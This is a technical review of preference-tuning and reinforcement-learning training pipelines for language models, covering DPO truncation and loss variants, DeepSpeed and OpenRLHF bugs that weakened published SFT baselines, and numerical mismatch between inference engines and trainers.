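| Axolotl | Drops the pair |
| Unsloth | Mostly does what TRL does |

The maintainers kept the setting, but Hugging Face has since deprecated "keep_end" and plans to remove it in TRL 2.0. The discussion includes no measurements of how either option affects a trained model.

When TRL keeps the start of a text that is too long, it cuts off the token that marks the end of the response, so the policy learns nothing about stopping from that pair. OpenRLHF forces an end token onto the shortened text, which marks an incomplete answer as finished. If many of the chosen responses are too long, that could plausibly teach the policy to stop mid-sentence. Dropping the pair avoids both problems, and Gallouédec also thought it made more sense, but it removes long answers from the data.

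Hugging Face's *test dpo trainer*, a copy of TRL's tests from 2025, has separate length limits for the prompt and the response. TRL's August 2026 documentation lists only the combined limit, so a long prompt can now leave little or no room for the response.

Truncation also caused one of the better-documented DPO bugs, in TRL 0.16.0 (2025). The trainer padded all the texts in a batch to the same length before cutting them. *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, a report by jdebaer, describes how keeping only the end of each text could then leave a short answer with nothing but padding. The code summed over no tokens and gave the answer a log-probability of 0, equivalent to a probability of 1. Since the reference model would normally give 0 as well, the pair would train only the other response. The visible symptom was an invalid number in the logs, and the report mentions no effect on scores.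 TRL's current documentation requires truncation before padding, which should prevent this.

### Which tokens count

As of March 2026, TRL's loss mask assigns 0 to every prompt token and 1 to every response token. If a response contains tool output, the mask appears to include that text in the loss, although the policy didn't write it.

With the standard DPO loss, failing to mask the prompt changes almost nothing. The prompt's log-probabilities are the same in both texts, so they cancel when the loss subtracts one text's total from the other's. This is why code like the TRL example mentioned in the forum question, which left the prompt attached to both responses, can work. The cancellation fails if truncation cuts the two prompts differently. It also fails if the loss averages over tokens, because the code then divides the same prompt total by two different lengths.

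### Summing or averaging the log-probabilities

The standard loss compares sums of token log-probabilities. The length-normalised version divides each sum by the number of tokens in the response:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\frac{\Delta(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\Delta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)\right)$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is the same log-ratio as in the standard loss.

Suppose the chosen response has 50 tokens and the rejected one 500, and training has lowered the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. This is not far-fetched, since DPO often makes both responses less likely, as Lambert explains. The policy has learned nothing about which answer is better, but the sums are −0.5 and −5, so the summed loss falls as if it had:

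| Loss | $\beta$ | Loss before | Loss after | Initial weight of each chosen token | Initial weight of each rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.493 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Averaged | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Averaged | 5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Each weight is the size of the gradient with respect to one token's log-probability. Averaging removes the reward for length, but each token of the short response then counts ten times as much as a token of the long one.

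*Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, uses the averaged loss with $\beta=5$ for this reason. According to Hugging Face's list of recipes, the idea first appeared in an appendix to the SimPO paper, and the Allen Institute for AI adopted it for its Tülu 3 models. TRL offers it as "sigmoid_norm". The recipe doesn't set $\beta$, though, so anyone who copies it gets TRL's default of 0.1, a fiftieth of the value in *Limite 1B*. At 0.1, the two responses would have to differ by 10 per token, a factor of about 22,000 in probability, for the margin in the loss to reach 1. The loss would hardly ever level off, so it would do little to keep the policy close to the reference model.

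LD-DPO is a compromise that counts the longer response in full up to the length of the shorter one and gives the remaining tokens a smaller weight. In its summary, Hugging Face suggests 0.5 as a starting point for this weight and says that the method reduces verbosity while preserving quality. In the example, a weight of 0.5 brings the loss after the change to 0.587.

Dividing by length is considered an error in GRPO but a fix in DPO, which is a little odd, because in both cases the derivation gives a sum and dividing changes what the policy learns. *DPO Unchained* (2025) argues that a broader theory of human choice can accommodate length normalisation, but that doesn't show that it trains better models. The practical case for it depends on the data. Lambert notes that for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a 32B Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6B Qwen model. If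 two such models write responses of different lengths, a policy trained with the summed loss will learn the difference in length along with the difference in quality.

### The reference model's numbers

TRL computes the reference model's log-probabilities during training by default, but it can compute them in advance. This option doesn't work with streamed datasets, the memory-saving Liger code, or variants that update the reference model during training. In full training of a 7B policy with Adam, the reference model takes only about 14 of the 126 GB needed, so Lambert's claim that computing the log-probabilities in advance halves peak memory is too optimistic for full training with Adam.

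Numerical precision can matter more than timing. A 500-token response might have a log-probability of −400. Near 400, bf16 values are 2 apart, so storing the total in bf16 can shift it by up to 1, or 0.1 after multiplying by the usual $\beta$ of 0.1. Code should therefore keep these sums in 32 bits. The model's own precision can also vary by accident, depending on how the user loads it. TRL loads a model in 32 bits by default when the user passes its name. If the user first loads the model with Transformers version 5, it normally has the precision in its configuration, often bf16.

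Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the policy and the reference model would compute different log-probabilities for the same text even with identical weights. TRL disables dropout in both models by default. This makes no difference for most newer open models, because their configurations already set dropout to zero.

With LoRA, the reference model is usually the base model with its adapters turned off. Early versions of TRL also let users pass a separate reference model, which made it unclear which one the loss should use. The release notes for TRL 0.7.11 (*DPO important fixes*, early 2024) list a new error message for this case and a fix for padding in the DPO trainer.

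If an adapter already contains supervised training, switching it off gives the model from before that training. This is the wrong reference, because DPO should start from the supervised model. According to the August 2026 documentation, TRL correctly uses the model from just before DPO began. A quick test for all of these mistakes is to check that the loss starts at 0.693 for every pair. If it doesn't, the precision, the dropout or the reference is probably wrong.

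### Do the variants beat DPO?

TRL's DPO trainer alone has 15 loss types, most of them from papers that report an improvement. For instance, TR-DPO, which moves the reference model towards the policy every few hundred steps, beat DPO by up to 19% in its paper, as judged by GPT-4. Such comparisons rarely control for everything described above.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) implemented 20 losses, including DPO, in one codebase with the same data, optimiser and learning rate. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each loss and tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 19 comparisons, some differences could appear significant by chance, so Li counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0026.

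| Loss | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss is worth about one percentage point and that people can safely use plain DPO.

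The first half of that claim is too strong. DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so with five runs each, a variant would have needed a lead of five or six points to pass the test. The experiment can't rule out that ORPO's four-point lead is real. That lead may have little to do with preferences, since ORPO includes ordinary supervised training on the chosen answers, which scored 54.4% on its own. The p-values also depend on a spread that is hard to explain. Li's framework never passed the random seed to the part of PyTorch that shuffles the data, and 12 of the 20 loss functions ended with exactly the same training loss on all five seeds, yet the results show a spread in accuracy for every one of them. After correcting the seeding, Li retrained only five methods at this size, and their ranking held.

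SimPO's bad result probably comes from its settings. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, uses no reference model, and requires a minimum gap between the two responses. Li ran it with $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, which requires an average gap of 5 per token. Hugging Face lists the SimPO paper's settings as $\beta=2.5$ and a margin of 1.375, which requires a gap of 0.55. Li's settings for SimPO were therefore evidently not the published defaults, although Li says that each method used them.

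With the same settings, SimPO scored highest at 7B, at 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. Li attributes the reversal to model size and notes that the 7B SimPO model was unusually good at putting its answers in the expected format. The 7B ranking rests on effectively one run per method, because the seed fix didn't extend to that size. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the five methods Li tested at 1.5B differed by only 0.54 points, so much of the gap on GSM8K may come from answer format.

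Implementations with the same name can use different losses. Li's formula for IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic curve with a squared error, uses summed log-probabilities. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the IPO option in a related trainer, TPO, as using averaged log-probabilities. TRL's IPO code was also faulty until version 0.7.11, so its IPO results from before early 2024 are weak evidence about the method.

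Lambert thinks the choice among these losses matters far less than the starting model and the data. Li's experiment is consistent with that, although it used only one model family and one kind of task. A claim that some variant beats DPO should at least come with a tuned $\beta$ for both methods and several working seeds. At 3B, two of Li's DPO runs that differed only in the seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%, a larger gap than many papers report between methods.

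## Which framework bugs have changed published conclusions?

Two bugs in open training libraries made supervised fine-tuning (SFT) look weaker than it is in several published comparisons. Researchers had reported that *mixed-policy* methods, which learn from written demonstrations and the policy's own rollouts in a single stage, beat both SFT alone and the usual recipe of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. When Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) fixed the bugs and repeated the comparison in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, the usual recipe beat the mixed-policy methods on mathematics.

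### The optimiser that saw one micro-batch

A full batch of training examples often doesn't fit in GPU memory, so the trainer splits it into *micro-batches*. It computes the gradient for each micro-batch in turn, adds the gradients up, and updates the weights once at the end. This is called gradient accumulation. DeepSpeed can save more memory by keeping the optimiser's data in the computer's main memory and running Adam on the CPU, which is called CPU offloading. With both features on, a correct update goes like this:

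1. The GPU computes the gradient for the first micro-batch, and DeepSpeed copies it to CPU memory.
2. The GPU computes the gradients for the later micro-batches, and DeepSpeed adds them to the first.
3. Adam uses the total to update the weights.

From September 2024, DeepSpeed copied gradients to the CPU only after the first micro-batch. The GPU still added up the gradients correctly, but Adam's updates left out those from later micro-batches.

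Limozin and colleagues tested the bug on four GPUs with batches of 64 examples. If each micro-batch held one example, every GPU would process 16 examples but use only one, so only four of the 64 would affect the update. The run would take just as long as a correct one, and the loss would still fall. The gradient would be too small, but Adam mostly cancels a constant factor in gradient size, so the damage probably came from discarding most of the data, which made each update much noisier.

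DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* introduced the bug while correcting the code's micro-batch counter. That change's description explains that the counter had run from 1 to 4 in the first update and from 0 to 3 afterwards, and that the code had copied gradients at the wrong steps. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, someone had already pointed out the new bug in a comment on the earlier change. The bug remained until DeepSpeed's developers accepted a correction from Limozin. The release notes for DeepSpeed 0.19.0 list the correction among the changes since 0.18.9.

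The bug affects DeepSpeed runs that use ZeRO stage 1 or 2, an offloaded optimiser and more than one micro-batch per update. TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory can all run DeepSpeed this way. Anyone relying on an SFT result from that period should check for this combination, although many papers don't report these settings.

### An average of averages

The second bug concerns the loss. In SFT, the loss should be the average over all response tokens in the batch. OpenRLHF instead averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged those averages. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 response tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 90 with an average loss of 1.0:

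| Micro-batch | Tokens | Average loss | Correct weight per token | Weight per token with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Second | 90 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.0056 |

The correct loss is (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1, but the buggy code gives (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5. The gradient uses the same weights, so a token in the first micro-batch affects training nine times as much as one in the second. GRPO's averaging rules also weight tokens differently, but the developers chose those weights. With this bug, a token's weight depends on which other examples share its micro-batch, so changing the micro-batch size to fit a smaller GPU would change the training.

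The same error occurs when each GPU averages its own loss and the trainer then averages over GPUs. To correct it, each GPU adds up its token losses and divides by the total number of tokens across all GPUs. It then multiplies by the number of GPUs, because the trainer later averages the gradients. If two GPUs each hold one of the micro-batches above, the results are 0.4 and 1.8, which average to the correct 1.1. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* explains that gradient accumulation needs the same care, since scaling each micro-batch's loss correctly requires the token counts of the others.

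Limozin and colleagues trace the bug to code for pretraining, where every micro-batch has the same number of tokens. They credit two blog posts from October 2024 with documenting it, one by Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth and one by a team at Hugging Face. verl's developers corrected their code more than a year later, in November 2025, and OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory still had the bug when Limozin and colleagues wrote their paper in April 2026.

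Limozin and colleagues also submitted a correction to OpenRLHF. The correction isn't in the news list on the OpenRLHF package page, which runs to September 2026, but that list mostly covers new features. Users who train on responses of uneven length may want to check the loss code in their version.

### How much the bugs lowered the baseline

To measure each bug's effect, Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They ran the training in OpenRLHF with both bugs, with one fixed, and with both fixed, and also in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. They ran each set-up three times with different random seeds. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

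| SFT set-up | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimiser repaired | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimiser bug clearly lowered scores, since fixing it alone added 5.1 points. With both bugs fixed, OpenRLHF matched verl. The evidence that the averaging bug lowered scores is much weaker. Fixing it added only 0.8 points in one comparison and 0.6 in the other, and with three runs per set-up, gains that small could be chance. Fixing it did make the training loss much steadier.

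### The mixed-policy methods against a working baseline

Limozin and colleagues compared the two-stage recipe with five mixed-policy methods that used the same base model and training problems. The averages below are the ones the methods' own papers reported, over six mathematics tests:

| Method | How it uses demonstrations | Its SFT baseline | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | Adds one to each group of rollouts | OpenRLHF, with both bugs | 50.1 |
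| ReLIFT | Alternates between SFT and RL | LLaMA-Factory, settings unpublished | – |
| SRFT | Combines the SFT and RL losses in each batch | A much lower learning rate | 53.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | Starts some rollouts with part of one | Copied from LUFFY | 51.8 |
| HPT | Switches to SFT when every rollout fails | Not described in detail | 52.7 |

With the bugs fixed, SFT alone averaged 52.2 on these tests, higher than LUFFY and Prefix-RFT, whose papers had reported that they outperformed SFT. Adding 500 steps of GRPO raised the average to 57.0, which is 3.8 points above SRFT, the best of the five.

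The optimiser bug affected only the baselines because the researchers had written their new methods in verl but trained the SFT models separately in other libraries. The averaging bug affected new methods too, because early versions of verl also had it. Limozin and colleagues fixed it in LUFFY and ReLIFT before rerunning them.

In those reruns, LUFFY averaged 46.3 instead of the published 50.1, and ReLIFT also scored lower on the tests its paper had reported. Each rerun used only one seed, so it is hard to say why. But the two-stage recipe's 3.8-point lead doesn't depend on the reruns, because it is measured against SRFT's published score.

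Compute doesn't explain the lead either. The full two-stage run, SFT followed by 500 steps of RL, did take about 14 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations by Limozin and colleagues' estimation method, roughly twice LUFFY's 6.65 × 10¹⁹. But they also tried a version with only 50 RL steps and a higher learning rate, which used 3.63 × 10¹⁹ operations and still averaged 55.6.

SRFT still scored higher than the two-stage recipe on three tests outside mathematics, 62.5 against 59.9. The reassessment therefore overturns the mixed-policy papers' claims about mathematics, but not every advantage they reported.

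The gap was far larger on Llama-3.1-8B. SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7 over five mathematics tests, 22.2 points above HPT, the best mixed-policy method. SFT alone averaged 33.9. The base Llama model was trained on much less mathematics than Qwen's mathematics model and rarely solved the problems, so its early rollouts provided little reward for RL to learn from. After SFT, the policy earned about 60% of the possible reward when RL began, while LUFFY and ReLIFT never passed 30% in 500 steps.

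The 22.2 points don't measure the bugs' effect. The experiments that turned each bug on and off used only Qwen, and most of the Llama gap seems to come from doing SFT first. Three of the five mixed-policy scores also came from papers that used a simpler prompt for Llama.

Mixed-policy training might still help a model that has already had proper SFT, but the papers didn't test this because they were proposing to replace the two-stage recipe. The ReLIFT and HPT baselines are also only assumed to have had the optimiser bug, because neither paper gives the full SFT settings.

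### A learning rate that cost as much as the bugs

SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason. Its developers trained it with a learning rate of 0.000005, a tenth of the rate used for LUFFY and ReLIFT, and with batches twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues copied these settings in verl, SFT averaged 48.3 on the six tests from the bug experiment, compared with 53.8 under LUFFY's settings.

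The 5.5-point difference is almost as large as the 5.7 points lost to the two bugs together. SRFT averaged 55.9 on those tests, so its lead over SFT alone was 7.6 points with the weak settings and 2.1 with the better ones. The code ran as configured, so no bug fix could have corrected this comparison.

### Failed rollouts that count as wrong answers

Other faults arise when part of a run fails and the framework keeps running. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters and colleagues audited 50 repositories and scored each from 0 to 3. A 0 means the code shows every failure next to its results, and a 3 means failures change the headline number. Of the 15 reinforcement learning frameworks in the audit, 12 scored 2 and three scored 3.

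| Library | Score | What its code did in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers | 3 | Gave a whole group zero if its shared reward function crashed |
| Trinity-RFT | 3 | Marked timed-out rollouts as failed, but didn't check the mark before training |
| ms-swift | 3 | Gave zero if it couldn't read an AI judge's score |
| verl | 2 | Gave zero if a reward calculation timed out in one of its reward managers |
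| open-r1 | 2 | Gave zero if the program that runs generated code failed |
| rLLM | 2 | Dropped episodes with no valid rollout and didn't pass on the count |
| slime | 2 | Discarded groups in which every rollout had the same reward |
| ART | 2 | Discarded rollouts with zero advantage by default |

TRL marks a failed reward as missing, but if there is only one reward function, the rollout still counts as a wrong answer. TRL adds up the reward functions' outputs with a sum that ignores missing values, so with nothing left to add, the total is zero.

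Some of these faults harm training more than others. A false zero for one rollout can penalize a correct answer, while zeros for the whole group only remove the learning signal.

Discarding groups with equal rewards barely hurts GRPO training, but it can distort the reported success rate. Suppose the policy always solves 50 of 100 prompts, never solves 10, and solves the other 40 half the time. Its true success rate is 70%, but the logged rate would be 50% if it included only the remaining groups.

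The audit is based on reading code, so it shows what can happen in a run but not how often it did. Masters and colleagues also argue for their own reporting format, and one of their examples is overstated. They credit Dr. GRPO's change to loss averaging with gains of 7.3 and 15.7 points on the AIME 2024 competition problems, but those figures compare a model trained with Dr. GRPO to SimpleRL-Zero and Prime-Zero, which other groups had trained separately. When Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO directly, accuracy was similar.

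### Results that change with the vLLM version

Upgrading the inference engine can also change training, even if the training code stays the same. Masters and colleagues cite a report from an OpenRLHF user whose reward curves differed between vLLM 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 with the same random seed. PRIME-RL's developers also reported worse reward curves after a vLLM upgrade in a post on vLLM's forum, *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*. They suspected a change in how vLLM samples tokens. Changing the point at which vLLM exported its token probabilities didn't seem to affect the reward.

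A single pair of curves is weak evidence of a bug, because two engine versions can give different curves by chance even with the same seed. A tiny rounding difference can change one sampled token, which then changes the rollouts and all later updates. Several runs with each version would show whether one is consistently worse.

Some failures are much easier to recognise. In one verl report, the engine returned empty rollouts and training continued. In a report about ms-swift, a Gemma model produced garbage and the run also continued. Reading a few rollouts from each stage of training would catch both.

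### How to catch these bugs

Training the same model in a second framework is a good check only if the two don't share the faulty code. A comparison with verl exposed the optimiser bug because verl doesn't use DeepSpeed. A comparison between OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory could have missed it, since both can use the same DeepSpeed code. Early verl had the same averaging bug as the other frameworks, so comparing against it wouldn't have revealed that bug.

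Final scores are also a slow and expensive way to find a bug, and training curves give more specific clues. In Limozin and colleagues' runs, the optimiser bug lowered the gradient norm, which measures the gradient's overall size, and shifted the average loss. The averaging bug didn't affect the gradient norm but made the loss fluctuate. A low gradient norm looks harmless without a reference, so they compared theirs with those from verl and from DeepSpeed running entirely on the GPU. The repaired version matched both.

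Known-answer tests need even fewer resources. A developer can run a small model on the same 100 tokens as one batch and as two micro-batches, and check that the gradients agree. With uneven micro-batches, this test would detect the averaging bug, and it would also detect the optimiser bug if it used CPU offloading.

DeepSpeed's developers added a test of this kind while fixing another bug in the offloading code. *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* describes how, in a less common setup, the code kept only the last gradient instead of the first. The developer trained a three-layer network with and without offloading. The weights differed by up to 0.002, twice the learning rate, before the fix and by less than 0.00000001 after it. The new test also checks that the bug Limozin found doesn't return.

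The choice of optimiser can affect whether a test reveals a gradient-scaling error. DeepSpeed's *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0* describes a bug that divided every gradient by 65,536. Adam can hide much of an error like this, but with plain gradient descent the weights would hardly move. Navigara's *DeepSpeed*, a page that tracks the project's development, describes a later change that the project's developers tested with plain gradient descent for this reason.

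None of these tests would have caught SRFT's low learning rate. To catch problems like that, researchers have to tune the baseline as carefully as the method they propose, and publish the settings for both.

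## Why does the inference engine disagree with the trainer, and what harm follows?

The inference engine and the trainer load the same weights, so they should give each token the same probability. *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that the probabilities often differ. In runs with Qwen2.5-32B, vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 while FSDP gave the same tokens 0.

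Most tokens differ far less than that, but a difference can still change the next word. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B's answer to a competition problem. After "The problem states", the inference engine produced "that". The trainer gave the highest probability, 56%, to a colon and a line break.

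The policy gradient is an average over rollouts from the policy itself. With the two programs marked, a framework actually computes

$$\nabla J\approx\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta^{\text{eng}}}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta^{\text{tr}}(y)\big]$$

where $y$ is a rollout, $R(y)$ its reward, $\pi_\theta^{\text{eng}}$ the policy as the inference engine runs it, and $\pi_\theta^{\text{tr}}$ the policy as the trainer runs it. The formula is exact only if the two are the same distribution. If they differ, training that should be *on-policy* (learning from the current policy's own text) is off-policy from the first update.

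Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens and both have an advantage of +1, so training should change nothing. The engine gives the first token a probability of 0.6, and the trainer gives it 0.5. The average gradient on that token's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. The trainer raises the token's probability only because the engine samples it more often. If both tokens have an advantage of −1, the trainer lowers the first token's probability instead and moves further from the engine.

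Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) analyse this extra push, known as drift, in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. GRPO makes the advantages in a group average to zero, but that doesn't cancel the drift at each point in a text, because the expected advantage is positive on the way to a correct answer and negative after a mistake.

### Rounding and the order of addition

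Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Just above 1, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.0078 apart. If a program adds 0.003 to 1, the result rounds back to 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. GPUs usually keep the long sums inside a matrix multiplication in 32 bits, which makes these errors much smaller. But they round the results to bf16 between operations, and the errors pass through every later layer.

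The two programs add in different orders because they use different *kernels*, the routines that run on the GPU. Inference engines use kernels designed for generation, and a trainer can't use some of them. Even the same kernel may not add in the same order each time. Some kernels combine partial sums in whatever order the parallel threads finish, so repeating a calculation can give a different answer. Others divide the work differently when the batch size changes, so a token's probability can depend on how many other rollouts the engine is processing.

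Splitting the model over a different number of GPUs also changes the order. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* that the largest gap in a response grew when the engine and the trainer split the model more differently, and when responses were longer. The effect of length is partly automatic, since more tokens give more chances for an extreme gap.

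Lower precision widens the gap. Many teams generate rollouts in FP8, an 8-bit format, to save time. Li, Zhou and Lan measured a log-probability gap of about 0.02 per token with FP8, or a 2% change in probability, and below 0.001 with bf16. They trained small dense models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and the numerical gap stayed about the same size throughout training. *QUADS* (2026), a paper on 4-bit rollouts, describes its format as 32 times coarser than FP8.

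### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks each token's experts by score. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change the choice and send the token through different weights. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a switch that changes a token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.001.

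*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared vLLM with Hugging Face's Transformers, both in bf16, on about 12 million tokens for each of two models. It measured the gap between the two libraries' token probabilities in log-odds. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.73, for example, differ by 1 in log-odds.

| Gap between engine and trainer | Qwen1.5-14B, dense | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B |
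|---|---|---|
| Tokens with a gap above 1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |
| Gap that 0.1% of tokens exceed | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Largest gap | 2.13 | 19.38 |

In a sample of 6,000 positions, the two programs chose different experts in an average of 3.7 of the model's 24 layers, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. Their logits differed more when they disagreed in more layers. But even where all 24 layers agreed, the logits differed about three times as much as in the dense model. The two programs may have used different experts for earlier tokens, which affect the logits at later positions. Yu and colleagues therefore call routing a major amplifier of the mismatch, not its only source.

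### Sampling settings and tokenisation

A framework can create a mismatch even with perfect arithmetic. *Top-p sampling* keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a limit of 0.9, the engine drops the third and samples the others with probabilities 0.67 and 0.33, while the trainer still uses 0.6 and 0.3.

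In 2025, vLLM's V1 engine could not directly return the adjusted probabilities it sampled from. Yao, Liu and colleagues suspected that this explained the mismatch, so they patched vLLM to return those probabilities. They also made it compute its last layer in 32-bit precision. Both changes reduced the mismatch, but some remained.

The trainer may also receive different tokens from those the engine generated. If the framework converts a rollout to text and tokenises it again, a word that the policy generated as two tokens may come back as one. The trainer then raises or lowers the probability of a token that the policy never sampled. Li, Zhou and Lan avoid this by passing the token IDs directly to the trainer.

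### An engine that matches the trainer exactly

It is hard to prove that any of this causes a training run to fail, because a faulty reward or a bad setting can produce the same curves. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, describe four GRPO runs at ByteDance that trained Qwen3-14B-Base to reason with tools. All four collapsed, and the usual fixes didn't help. Some of the runs made only one update per batch, so reusing old rollouts couldn't be the whole explanation. The mismatch was a reasonable suspect, but there was no run without it for comparison. (The post's maintained version now limits its claims to the runs that support them.)

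*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* provides that comparison with VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match FSDP's bit for bit. VeXact and the trainer share the same model code and kernels, and the kernels add numbers in a fixed order regardless of batch size. This makes VeXact somewhat slower.

The first test used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with one update per batch and no clipping that could hide the effect. The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which trained on mathematics problems with responses of up to 20,480 tokens on 64 H100s. With vLLM the policy improved at first, then began to get worse after step 280:

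| Reward | vLLM before the decline | vLLM after the decline | VeXact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

Qwen3-1.7B, a small dense model, was also much less stable with vLLM than with VeXact. This is the best evidence that the mismatch alone can ruin a run, because only the engine's numerics changed. The GRPO version of the test gave the same result with three random seeds, a Llama model and a second dataset, which makes it less likely that the first pair of runs was a fluke.

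### Recomputing the old probabilities or taking them from the engine

Frameworks get the old probability in PPO's and GRPO's importance ratio in two ways. With *recomputation*, the trainer processes the rollouts once before the first update and stores its own probabilities. With *bypass*, it uses the ones the engine reported during generation:

$$\rho^{\text{recompute}}=\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{tr}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{tr}}},\qquad \rho^{\text{bypass}}=\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{tr}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{eng}}}$$

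Suppose the engine gives a token probability 0.20 and the trainer gives it 0.10. The engine samples the token twice as often as the trainer's version of the policy would, so each occurrence should count half. Recomputation gives a ratio of 0.10/0.10 = 1, so the token counts in full. Bypass gives 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, the right weight. But if the token has a negative advantage, 0.5 is below PPO's usual lower limit of 0.8, so clipping removes the token's gradient before the policy has changed.

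*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tests both recomputation and bypass with GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, making four updates per batch. With VeXact, where both methods give the same ratio, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to almost zero by about step 1,665. With vLLM and bypass, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

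The paper attributes bypass's failure to the numerator. The gradient still comes from the trainer's version of the policy, so an update can improve that version without improving the one that generates text. In the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics, 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. Zero is surprisingly good, since an update that helps one token usually hurts a few others. The paper didn't rerun bypass without clipping, so clipping could account for some of the damage.

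### Why average KL missed the problem

Many people monitor the KL divergence between the current and old policies for signs of trouble. Under recomputation, both KL estimates stayed nearly flat for 700 steps, although the reward had already more than halved. Both probabilities in the recomputed ratio come from the trainer, so this KL can't reflect a gap between the trainer and the engine. Under bypass, where the ratio includes the engine's probability, the estimates rose noticeably.

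Averaging also hides large differences on individual tokens. If one token in 1,000 differs by 1 in log-probability and the rest match, the average difference is only 0.001. With the simplest estimator, $k_1$, positive and negative differences cancel out.

The researchers saw the distortion only when they separated tokens with positive advantages from those with negative advantages. For each token, they calculated how far the importance ratio moved the loss from its value at a ratio of 1. With recomputation under vLLM, the two groups diverged, and the shift was larger for tokens with negative advantages. A bias can therefore build up in the updates while the average KL looks normal.

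### A trivial task that TRL could not learn

Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a much simpler failure. While testing TRL's new asynchronous GRPO trainer, its developers trained Qwen3-0.6B with a reward equal to the negative of its response length. The model only had to learn to stop immediately, which should take a handful of steps, but with TRL's default precision it hadn't learned this after 100 steps.

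| Trainer's stored weights | Trainer's arithmetic | vLLM | Learning rate | Learned the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Mostly bf16 | bf16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | bf16 | 0.000001 | No |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 32-bit | 0.000001 | Yes |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | bf16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| bf16 | bf16 | bf16 | 0.000001 | No |
| bf16 | bf16 | bf16 | 0.00001 | Yes |

The higher-precision trainer failed because vLLM ran at lower precision. TRL's ordinary synchronous trainer showed the same pattern, so stale rollouts did not cause it. Hugging Face says training failed exactly when the two precisions differed and the learning rate was too low, but the fifth row is an exception, because the precisions match there and the updates are too small to change most bf16 weights.

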